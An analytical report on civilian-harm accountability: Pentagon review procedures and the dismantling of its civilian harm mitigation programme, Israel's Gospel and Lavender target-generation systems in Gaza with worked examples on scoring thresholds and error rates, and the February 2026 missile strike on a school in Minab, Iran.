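A review of possible civilian harm usually starts with a report from the unit that carried out the strike, or from relatives, journalists or a monitoring group such as Airwars. Under the Pentagon's 2023 instruction on civilian harm, the review can go through three stages. In the initial review, staff compare the reported place and time with the military's record of strikes. If they find a match and have enough information, they open a civilian-harm assessment to decide whether it is more likely than not that American forces harmed civilians. A commander can also order a formal investigation, in which investigators can take sworn statements and examine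 why the strike went wrong.

The first stage needs an accurate strike log and a usable location. A wrong coordinate in either can lead staff to reject a true claim because no American aircraft seems to have been there. The second stage needs the weapon's video, the messages exchanged before the strike, images from before and after, and preferably evidence from the ground, such as photographs, hospital records and witnesses. Video alone is weak evidence because overhead footage doesn't show people inside a building, and the camera may be gone before rescuers dig them out.

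In 2021 the Times published an analysis of 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of civilian harm claims from the air war against Islamic State. Officials had accepted 216 of the claims, or about one in six. The records showed only one visit to a strike site, and interviews with witnesses or survivors in only two cases. Some of the rejected claims were no doubt false or concerned strikes by other countries, but with so few visits and interviews, officials often could not tell which.

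McNerney and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reached a similar view in a study commissioned by the Pentagon at Congress's request and released in January 2022. They found that the Pentagon was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm, and that its intelligence staff concentrated on the enemy and knew too little about civilians. They also found that in practice it demanded stronger proof than its stated standard required. In 2021, the Pentagon's inspectors had found that Central Command's files on casualty claims were inconsistent and might contain errors and omissions.

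There is no good public figure for the average length of an assessment. The better-known cases vary from weeks to years.

| Strike | Acknowledgement of civilian deaths | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mosul, Iraq, 17 March 2017 | 25 May 2017, after an investigation | 69 days |
| Baghuz, Syria, 18 March 2019 | November 2021, as the Times prepared to publish | About 2 years 8 months |
| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | 17 September 2021 | 19 days |
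| North-west Syria, 3 May 2023 | 2 May 2024 | 1 year |
| Yemen, spring 2025 | August 2026 | More than a year |

The Kabul review was the fastest of these, and conditions there were unusually favourable to a quick answer. The strike hit a capital city with many journalists, during an evacuation watched around the world. Reporters could reach the house within hours, which was rarely possible in rural Syria or Somalia. After the Baghuz bombing, by contrast, the Pentagon opened a new review only after the Times reported on it, and finished in May 2022, more than three years after the bombing.

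The Pentagon's annual report confirmed 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded in Yemen, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Airwars had tracked reports of at least 224 deaths. The official count for the year left out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

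Allies can also be slow to acknowledge civilian harm. According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, Dutch aircraft took part in a 2015 attack in Iraq that set off a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians, but the Dutch public learned of their country's responsibility only in 2019.

### A plan with 133 parts

In 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, Congress required the Pentagon to adopt a policy on civilian casualties. Central Command already had its own rules, but the Pentagon had still not issued a common policy when the missile hit Ahmadi's car. On 27 January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan for civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR). The Intercept (2025) attributed this change to years of damning investigations by the press, outside groups and the military itself. The Pentagon released the plan on 25 August, almost a year after the Kabul strike.

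The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, spread over four phases that ended in September 2025. It drew on nine earlier studies and incorporated 61 of their 68 recommendations, according to GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office. The schedule was tight, with 99 of the actions due by the end of September 2023.

Most of the work before a strike was finding out about civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) described real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks to them. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman) explained that specialists at the regional commands watched who went in and out of a building to judge whether it was, say, a headquarters or a school, and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Some specialists acted as a "red team" to challenge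 the evidence for a target.

This part of the plan most directly addressed the error in Kabul. The Army reopened a red-team training school in August 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. A red team can ask what else would explain a man loading containers into a car. But it is a fully independent check only if it also has information from other sources, which is why the mapping mattered. Neither the red team nor the mapping staff could veto a strike, but a commander would at least have heard their objections.

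After a strike, new assessment cells at the commands would review claims of harm. A shared data platform would store their findings, so that staff at one command could learn from a mistake at another. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required, would train staff, support the commands and keep a record of lessons learned. By 2025 the centre had given 212 people basic training.

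### Seven objectives mostly done, then none finished

The Pentagon inspector general's office evaluated the plan between October 2024 and September 2025 and published its findings in May 2026 (DoD OIG, 2026). It concluded that by February 2025 the department had mostly implemented seven of the 11 objectives and partly implemented the other four. An appendix to the evaluation lists six as mostly implemented and five as partly implemented, without explaining the difference.

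The label "mostly complete" was also generous. It applied to an action if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished or still expected to finish by the end of September 2025, and to an objective if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. In principle, an objective could therefore count as mostly complete with little more than a quarter of the assigned work on course and none of it finished. The inspectors gave the label to the objective that included the data platform. They described the platform as on track for first use on 1 October 2025, although people who tested the software had found it unusable.

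The programme caused some of its own delays. Fourteen organisations told the inspectors that they had struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, after the final phase had begun. An official also admitted that the tracking data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disputed this and insisted that it had verified the commands' progress. But the inspectors said it had offered no new evidence, and policy officials had refused to let them use the tracking tool or watch a committee meeting.

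Meeting every deadline would still have left a few gaps. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. It also had not specified how certain intelligence must be before a commander may treat a target as positively identified. The inspectors also complained that the Joint Staff's reporting rules gave no timelines for assessments. The Joint Staff replied that those rules covered only the first notification of an incident, and that the data platform would have standardised the rest.

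In February 2025, shortly after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, the acting policy chief and the Army each proposed closing or sharply reducing the centre. The Army also wanted to rescind the plan and the 2023 instruction. Ismay and Khan report in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that in early March officials told staff at the policy office that their office and the centre would both close. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre.

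By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision, but organisations acted as though he had. The steering committee did not meet again after December 2024, the Army stopped paying for the data platform and its red-team instructors, and one command had given up most of its CHMR staff and duties by March 2025. Another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might change. In July 2025 the inspectors reclassified all 11 objectives as at risk, and by the end of September the department had not fully implemented any of them.

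### How many people were left

Published staff numbers differ, mainly because they cover different groups. The original plan called for 166 full-time posts across the department. *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, a Just Security analysis by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, puts the number hired by the end of 2024 at more than 160. ProPublica's figure of a little under 200 is the broadest. The best source for the department's civilian protection centre alone is the centre's unreleased annual report, on which The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) is based.

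| Who is counted | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| People hired for CHMR across the department (Just Security) | More than 160 | About 10% |
| Everyone in the programme, including some part-timers (ProPublica) | Just under 200 | About 24 |
| The centre (The Intercept) | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command (ProPublica) | 16 | 1 |

The first two rows probably differ because some people did CHMR work alongside other duties. The Joint Staff, for instance, told the inspectors that it had only two CHMR posts and that other staff did the rest of the work in addition to their own jobs. Just Security counts seven staff at the centre instead of nine, apparently because it leaves out two members of the military. The figure of 16 for Central Command is the full staff its leaders wanted to keep, while its current commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has spoken of a team of ten, a difference that vacancies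 might explain. ProPublica and Cooper both say one person was left, though a ProPublica reporter who appeared on NPR with Bowman said the command had lost everyone.

Central Command then went to war with Iran. In May 2026 a senator asked Cooper whether his staff had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools there, and he said they had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports. Even working around the clock for two days, they would have had only a little over an hour for each. He said they had matched only one report to an American strike.

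An hour may be enough for an initial review, since the staff mainly have to compare a place and date with the strike log, but it is not enough to interview anyone or find out whether the log is wrong. Many of the reports could have concerned Israeli strikes, which Israel reviews itself. Bowman's sources said in August that scores of incidents in the war, including many attributed to Israel, deserved at least an initial review.

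After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and found that the command had no procedure for receiving it. The Pentagon redirected Airwars to the centre, which had nine staff. Defence officials told The Intercept that the centre was barred from investigating major incidents, including the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argued in *From Promise to Peril* that the retreat had also left victims without access to amends.

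### What the commanders wanted

Hegseth had polled the heads of the 11 combatant commands in early 2025. According to ProPublica, he offered them three choices: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, and the other two rejected all three options. ProPublica presents this as unanimous opposition, which seems fair because no option kept the programme intact and nine commanders picked the one that preserved the most of it.

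Their reasons were mostly military. Central Command's leaders warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make American operations less efficient. Commands and Joint Staff officials told the inspector general the same and added that striking the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff from their normal work. In *Pentagon closing offices focused on reducing civilian casualties* (Fadel, 2025), Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command during Trump's first term, said the work could add precision and was meant to inform commanders, not restrict them.

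Hegseth saw the programme as part of a culture of lawyers and "overbearing rules of engagement" that held troops back. The Army's leaders objected more specifically that it was redundant. Forces still have lawyers, no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates, but those checks mostly take the description of the target as given, and the CHMR specialists were there partly to test that description. If the Army meant that ordinary intelligence staff could do the same work, RAND's finding that those staff knew too little about civilians is evidence against that claim.

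Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, gave the Pentagon's formal reply in December 2025. He told the inspector general that the department was obeying the law, because it had named a senior official for civilian-harm policy and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, but promised a review of the centre by the end of January 2026 and of the policy by the end of the year. The inspector general was not persuaded, because the law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy and gives the centre specific tasks. The data platform was supposed to support three of the centre's nine legal purposes.

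Whether the cuts led to more deaths is harder to establish. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. That is plausible, but the administration had also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of targets. A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the cuts, and the same problem arises with Maven in Somalia. The Pentagon had also made the programme's value hard to prove. In 2024 GAO found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement and recommended performance goals, but the department rejected the recommendation.

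The centre might not have had much influence even with a full staff. One defence official told The Intercept that it was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen, and another thought Hegseth's deputies would have sidelined it however many staff it had.

### An AI assistant and a partial revival

The centre built a prototype AI assistant while it was losing staff. Its developers loaded civilian-harm data into AskSage, an AI platform that the Army already used, so that military staff could quickly analyse the civilian environment around an operation. The Intercept reported that the assistant cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97% in one Army exercise. Several more units have asked for it. The centre also used the spread of the Maven Smart System to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of civilians in an area. One defence official called this a "better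 layer of protection".

These assessments appear from the description to analyze where civilians are and what they depend on, not whether a strike killed any. A 97% cut would shorten a ten-hour job to 18 minutes, so one person could produce about 33 times as many. In output alone, that would more than offset the loss of more than three-quarters of the centre's staff. But somebody still has to check the results, and The Intercept gave no figure for how often the assistant was wrong or missed something.

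The assistant's usefulness also depends on its data. The department stopped work on the platform that would have collected findings from past strikes, so the assistant may never have access to those findings.

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a proposal to revive the programme with 70 full-time staff and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The proposal would let every regional command rebuild a team. Seventy is 35% of 200, so the proposal amounts to the first option in Hegseth's poll, which nine commanders had accepted more than a year earlier. Officials told ProPublica that the same commanders endorsed the proposal.

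Funding is also uncertain. In 2024 the department estimated that the full plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, according to Just Security, and the Pentagon's request for 2027 appears to include nothing specifically for the programme.

Hegseth had not approved the revival by the end of August 2026, and no decision seems to have become public since. In September the United States did not attend a Brussels meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it founded with the Netherlands in 2023. A Pentagon spokesperson had earlier told ProPublica that the department "remains committed" to its responsibilities in this area.

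## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Outsiders can seldom tell which American strikes Maven influenced. They know more about Israel's targeting in Gaza because intelligence officers who used two target-generation systems described them to journalists. The Israeli military disputes much of what the officers said and has not released the records that could resolve the dispute.

The war began after a Hamas-led attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. By August 2026 Israeli forces had killed more than 73,000 people in Gaza, according to the territory's Health Ministry.

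### One system for buildings, another for people

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings that militants may be using, and an error may put a family home on a list as a weapons store. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. If it wrongly lists a rescue worker as a fighter, the army may then look for his home.

The Gospel became widely known through +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, had said that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates an increase of 72,900% by assuming that the machine produced 100 targets every day for a year, though that may have been its highest daily output.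 Staff handling one target at a time would have had about a week for each at the old rate and about 14 minutes at 100 a day.

The army did not necessarily attack all of those nominated targets. Israel announced it had struck 15,000 targets by the 35th day of the war, or nearly 430 a day, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary of a later +972 investigation. TRT Haber is openly hostile to Israel, but it attributes the 15,000 figure to the Israeli military.

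### How a score becomes a list

Most of what is public about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously. They said that after 7 October the army decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, where before it had done this only to senior commanders. It had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it needed a quick way to find them.

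According to the officers, developers gave Lavender data about known militants. The software learned which characteristics the militants shared, looked for those among most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.

The full list of characteristics Lavender uses is secret. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar machine: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war, civilians also lose phones and flee their homes, so these signs become weaker evidence of militancy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though it could not establish exactly what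 went into Lavender.

The training data may have been wrong too. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 that the team had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers. If so, the software learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy.

Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers who use it have examples of the group they are looking for, but none of people known to be outside it. Everyone else is "unlabelled" and may or may not belong to the group. The method suits an army that has identified some militants but has no register of confirmed civilians. Without confirmed civilians to test the software on, developers cannot directly count how often it flags a civilian by mistake, so somebody has to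 check a sample by hand.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the quality of the scores. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Gaza has 40,000 militants and three thresholds produce the following lists.

| Threshold | People listed | Militants listed | Militants missed | Civilians wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 14,700 | 25,300 | 300 |
| 80 | 37,000 | 33,300 | 6,700 | 3,700 |
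| 70 | 50,000 | 38,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |

Lowering the threshold identifies many militants that a higher one would miss, but it also lists many civilians, and civilians make up a growing share of the names added as it falls. Going from 80 to 70 adds 13,000 names, of which 8,300 (64%) are civilians, although the error rate for the whole list is 24%. An accuracy figure measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the names that a lower one adds.

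B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that on days when the army ran out of people in Gaza with high enough scores, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. Officers also sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. If B. is right, the demand for targets helped determine who counted as a militant.

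### 37,000 people, 90% accuracy and 20 seconds

Four of +972's six sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One source, B., said this was the peak and that the total changed whenever officers moved the threshold. Nobody has published how many of the marked people the army attacked.

The 90% accuracy figure for Lavender comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that roughly nine in ten were correctly identified. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically. The public has only the sources' description of this check and cannot examine the sample, criteria or results.

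A 10 per cent error rate across a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people listed in error, if the sample represented the whole list and "error" meant the same thing throughout. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. Other problems are more serious. Staff drew the sample early, so it could not cover names that lower thresholds added later. +972 describes the result in one place as accuracy about a person's affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. A police officer employed by Hamas might count as correctly identified only under the first definition. And if the reviewers relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. Each of these problems would push the true number above 3,700.

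Even a correct list could lead to the wrong person's death. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Checking a sample of names only for Hamas membership would have missed these errors, because the named man may have belonged to Hamas even though someone else had his phone.

The 20-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own work and thought he had "zero added value as a human". TRT Haber presents the figure as the army's average, which overstates his testimony. However, more than one source said that the only human check required before a strike on a junior target was to confirm that he was a man, because the armed groups' military wings include no women. Officers could do this by listening to a voice. Although the voice is separate evidence, this check can't catch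 a man listed by mistake.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the checks would take nearly 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working ten-hour days could finish in a month. Ten minutes might not be enough to prove that someone was a militant, but it would let an officer open the evidence and ask who was using the phone. An army of Israel's size could surely have found 20 officers. Another source defended the short check, saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and that in war one has to accept the software's margin of error. The short checks were therefore partly a choice about how much care a junior target deserved.

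### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. In June 2024 it said that its Gospel software points analysts to places that may be connected with armed groups, and that an authorised officer must approve any target.

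These statements describe the rules, while the six officers described actual practice, so both accounts could be accurate if staff routinely skipped the required independent examination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) noted that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

But the denial that any system tries to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Israeli media reported the lecture at the time, and +972 later obtained footage and slides of it. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, so the lecture supports the officers' description of the software more than their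 description of the checks.

The evidence about the checks is weaker because it rests on anonymous testimony, which Fortune (2024) could not verify. RUSI, a London defence think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully verify it without access to the systems, though it thought the evidence pointed to prioritising speed over accuracy. Some of the testimony was against the officers' own interest, which counts in its favour. One officer admitted adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

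One of the officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but others said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war and the list grew in the following weeks. In September 2026 Israeli soldiers described the army's methods again in *Naza*, a documentary that won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film adds witnesses but is not wholly independent confirmation.

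### Mistakes and permitted deaths

According to two of +972's sources, the army decided in the first weeks of the war that officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Many of the civilian deaths in these strikes were therefore not targeting errors in the usual sense. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. The army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, recalled that his forces' limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

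The IDF replied that commanders assess the expected harm separately for each strike and do not attack when that harm would be excessive. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Civilian deaths caused by misidentification need a different remedy from those permitted by the army's limit on civilian deaths per strike. If the army bombs 1,000 listed men at home, ten civilians die with each of them, and 10% of the men are themselves civilians, the strikes kill 10,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent 100 of the strikes and save 1,100 people. The other 9,000 would still die because the limit allows their deaths. In this example, lowering the limit would help far more than improving the algorithm.

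The categories can overlap. A source told +972 that in October 2023 the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to strike the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal, whose location it knew only imprecisely. AURDIP's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a repost of another +972 investigation, quotes a military intelligence source as saying that when a target was in a tunnel, the army attacked a radius of tens or even hundreds of metres. In these cases, commanders knew that the location was uncertain and accepted more deaths to make up for it. On some nights, the army struck a house when the target wasn't inside, because nobody had checked again before the strike.

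Strikes like these seldom produce evidence that could correct the software. According to TRT Haber's summary of +972's reporting, the army records as a militant everyone it kills after the software has flagged them. If that is true, killing a wrongly flagged man is recorded as a success, much as striking a clinic is when the target folder lists it as a warehouse.

### A fact-finding body with 1,456 cases

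The General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, set up in 2014, is the military's main body for reviewing suspected wrongdoing in combat. A major general heads it, and its staff work outside the chain of command for the war. The IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024) explains that the staff collect operational records and open-source material, question commanders, and recommend changes to procedure. They pass their findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, whose office decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

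Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* calls the system's overall design sound, partly because military lawyers answer to other lawyers rather than to field commanders, but leaves open whether the system works in practice. A legal scholar who advised the commission that recommended the mechanism wrote the backgrounder. The mechanism's findings are legally privileged, which encourages soldiers to talk but makes it hard for outsiders to learn what the military has changed.

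The military's guideline allows an initial 30 days for a review. By 15 August 2024 it had referred 1,456 incidents to its review mechanism, which had completed 11 reviews, according to records obtained by the Israeli rights group Yesh Din and cited in Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*. In April 2025 the mechanism's head, Yoav Har-Even, said that 421 incidents were under investigation and that his staff had concluded 51, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The Jerusalem Post also counted 51, but reported that about 40 had gone straight to the lawyers because they were so serious. If so, the mechanism had completed only about 11 reviews itself, about as many as in August 2024.

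By August 2026 it had finished about 150, up from 11 two years earlier. At that rate of nearly six a month, the remaining 1,306 would take almost 19 years. This projection is crude, because staff can probably dismiss some cases quickly, but the backlog may also be larger, since Yesh Din's count of referrals stops in the summer of 2024.

Few reviews lead to a criminal investigation. A Yesh Din researcher, writing in +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, knew of four from this war. In roughly the decade before the war, the mechanism received 664 incidents, which led to 41 criminal investigations and one conviction. Military courts have convicted two soldiers over their conduct towards Palestinians in this war, one for abusing detainees and one for looting, but none over a strike.

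Firstpost reported that the monitoring group Action on Armed Violence searched English-language media and found 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli military had said it was investigating or would investigate. The military had closed seven cases (13%) without finding fault, and another 39 (75%) had no reported outcome. The headline of AURDIP's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse* wrongly counts both groups as closed. Cases reported in English probably get more attention than most, so the typical case may fare worse.

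Criminal investigations are a poor measure of correction, since an army can fix a faulty target list without charging anybody. But there is little public sign of such fixes either. None of the five decisions that the military published in August 2026 mentions targeting software, and neither do American assessments. The mechanism examines "exceptional incidents". According to Drop Site News, the military does not investigate a strike that kills scores of civilians to reach one commander, because it classes the strike as lawful combat. If a man was wrongly listed and killed at home with his family, the mechanism would probably not examine his case unless somebody outside the army made it well known.

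One of the five decisions describes a fault that an army could fix. In February 2024, troops in Khan Yunis fired a shell into a Médecins Sans Frontières building, killing two women. The military knew whose building it was, but the troops did not have the current information and had approached from behind, where they could not see the organisation's sign. The decision, issued two and a half years later, directed commanders to consider measures against those involved but announced no change in how such information reaches troops.

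### The World Central Kitchen convoy

The military can work much faster. On 1 April 2024 it killed seven people from World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, by striking their vehicles. The next day Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that Israeli forces had unintentionally hit innocent people, and by 3 April Israel was calling the attack a "tragic mistake", The Washington Times (2024) reported. Within days, investigators presented initial findings, and the chief of staff dismissed two officers and reprimanded three of higher rank.

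The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) gives the fullest official account. Troops saw a gunman on one of the charity's aid trucks and concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy, but the charity had hired armed guards without telling the military. After the trucks unloaded at a warehouse, troops mistook several people for armed men and watched them get into vehicles, which then left the agreed route. The troops tracked the vehicles for about half an hour and then attacked. According to DW, the charity has stressed that it coordinated its movements with the military and that its logo was on the cars' roofs.

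The troops had half an hour, 90 times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, and they tried to check independently by contacting the charity. They couldn't reach anyone and attacked anyway, although the lack of an answer, like the missing radio replies from Iran Air 655 and the Tornado, did not show whether the target was hostile. A rule that troops must hold fire on a registered aid convoy until they reach its operator would have made better use of the half-hour, but it could let Hamas fighters in a stolen car escape.

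The inquiry was fast partly because little was in dispute. The military knew it had fired, it had tracked the cars, and it had the charity's planned route on file. The charity could say who was in each car. Most of the dead were foreigners, and the strike further strained Israel's relations with its allies.

Publicity alone does not explain the speed. After five-year-old Hind Rajab was killed in January 2024, a recording of her call for help spread worldwide. Yet according to Drop Site News, the military said a month later that its initial inquiry suggested no troops had been in the area. The military did not acknowledge firing at the family's car until August 2026. By contrast, it released findings within a month after troops killed 15 people, including medical workers, at Tel al-Sultan in March 2025. That attack was recorded on a victim's phone.

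| Case | Time to check | First acknowledgement | Prosecutors' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior men on Lavender's list | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | None; the military denies the practice | None known |
| World Central Kitchen | About half an hour | 1 day | No criminal investigation, after 870 days |
| Tel al-Sultan | Not published | Within a month | Criminal investigation, after 514 days |
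| Hind Rajab | Not published | 933 days | Criminal investigation, after 933 days |

A quick inquiry can still be a poor one. The New Indian Express' *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reported that World Central Kitchen said at the time that the investigation lacked credibility, and that its founder, José Andrés, called the decision not to prosecute "wrong and painful". The military's account of the case lists dismissals and reprimands but no change in procedure. Almost a year after the convoy strike, troops at Tel al-Sultan again mistook emergency vehicles for a threat.

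If Lavender listed a man by mistake, his family would have much less evidence of the error than the charity had. They would have no agreed route on file with the army, and they would have to prove that he was not a militant without knowing why the software had scored him as one.

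## The strike on a school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A man whom Lavender wrongly listed had almost no way to show that he was a civilian, but the school had a website, murals on its outer walls and an entry on Google Maps. According to leaked findings, a US military database still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

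The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts differ on some points, including how far AI was to blame.

### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools nationwide were closing, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). One father fetched his son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. Ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions. Iranian media put the attack at around 10:45.

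The missiles probably landed where planners had aimed them. Reuters' visual investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the school and the base. Satellites detected no other strikes within five kilometres over the next two days. The late checks on coordinates and weapons would therefore have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the description of the building.

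The number of missiles that hit the school is less clear. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. An analysis in Just Security describes a third strike, and the Associated Press could not confirm any number.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars has identified 157 of them by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Iranian Red Crescent reported 175. Many outlets cite Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, but the Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's figure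 for all the dead. Some reporters may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars' range seems the most reliable because it starts from individual names.

### How a school stayed on record as a naval base

The building once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By mid-2015 a wall separated the future school from the rest, and builders added separate entrances between then and early 2016, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg reports that the work ended in 2017. Images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and one from December 2025 appears to show people gathered in the yard.

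The school still had ties to the IRGC. It belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with it, and some of its pupils were the children of officers at the base. Its published address was "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit under the IRGC's navy. Those ties did not make the school a lawful target, but they mean that an analyst who searched online for the brigade might well have found it.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not linked to the official database staff use to develop targets, and the analyst's remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but none updated the database.

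Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. Bloomberg's sources said the analyst noted "changes" at the site, but an American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The New York Times reported that the analyst had told one other person. A remark about new walls alone might have changed nothing even in a linked system, but if the analyst wrote "school", somebody should have filed a request to change the record, since only the organisation responsible for a record may alter it.

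The age of the imagery is also puzzling. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using pictures that had not been updated in seven years, which would date them to about 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the pictures did not show the school. But commercial satellites had captured the walls and playground markings by 2018. Perhaps the military's pictures were older or less sharp than reported. Or they may have shown the school, but reviewers who expected a naval facility saw only a walled building with a yard. In that case, newer pictures would have helped only if someone had compared them with old ones or looked at them without knowing how the site was labeled.

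Records of Iranian naval sites had probably received less attention than most. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for the database, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). President Trump then made Iran's navy one of the main targets of the war. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that a site already in the database may not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it. By then, staff may have only days to review it.

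### A database from the 1980s

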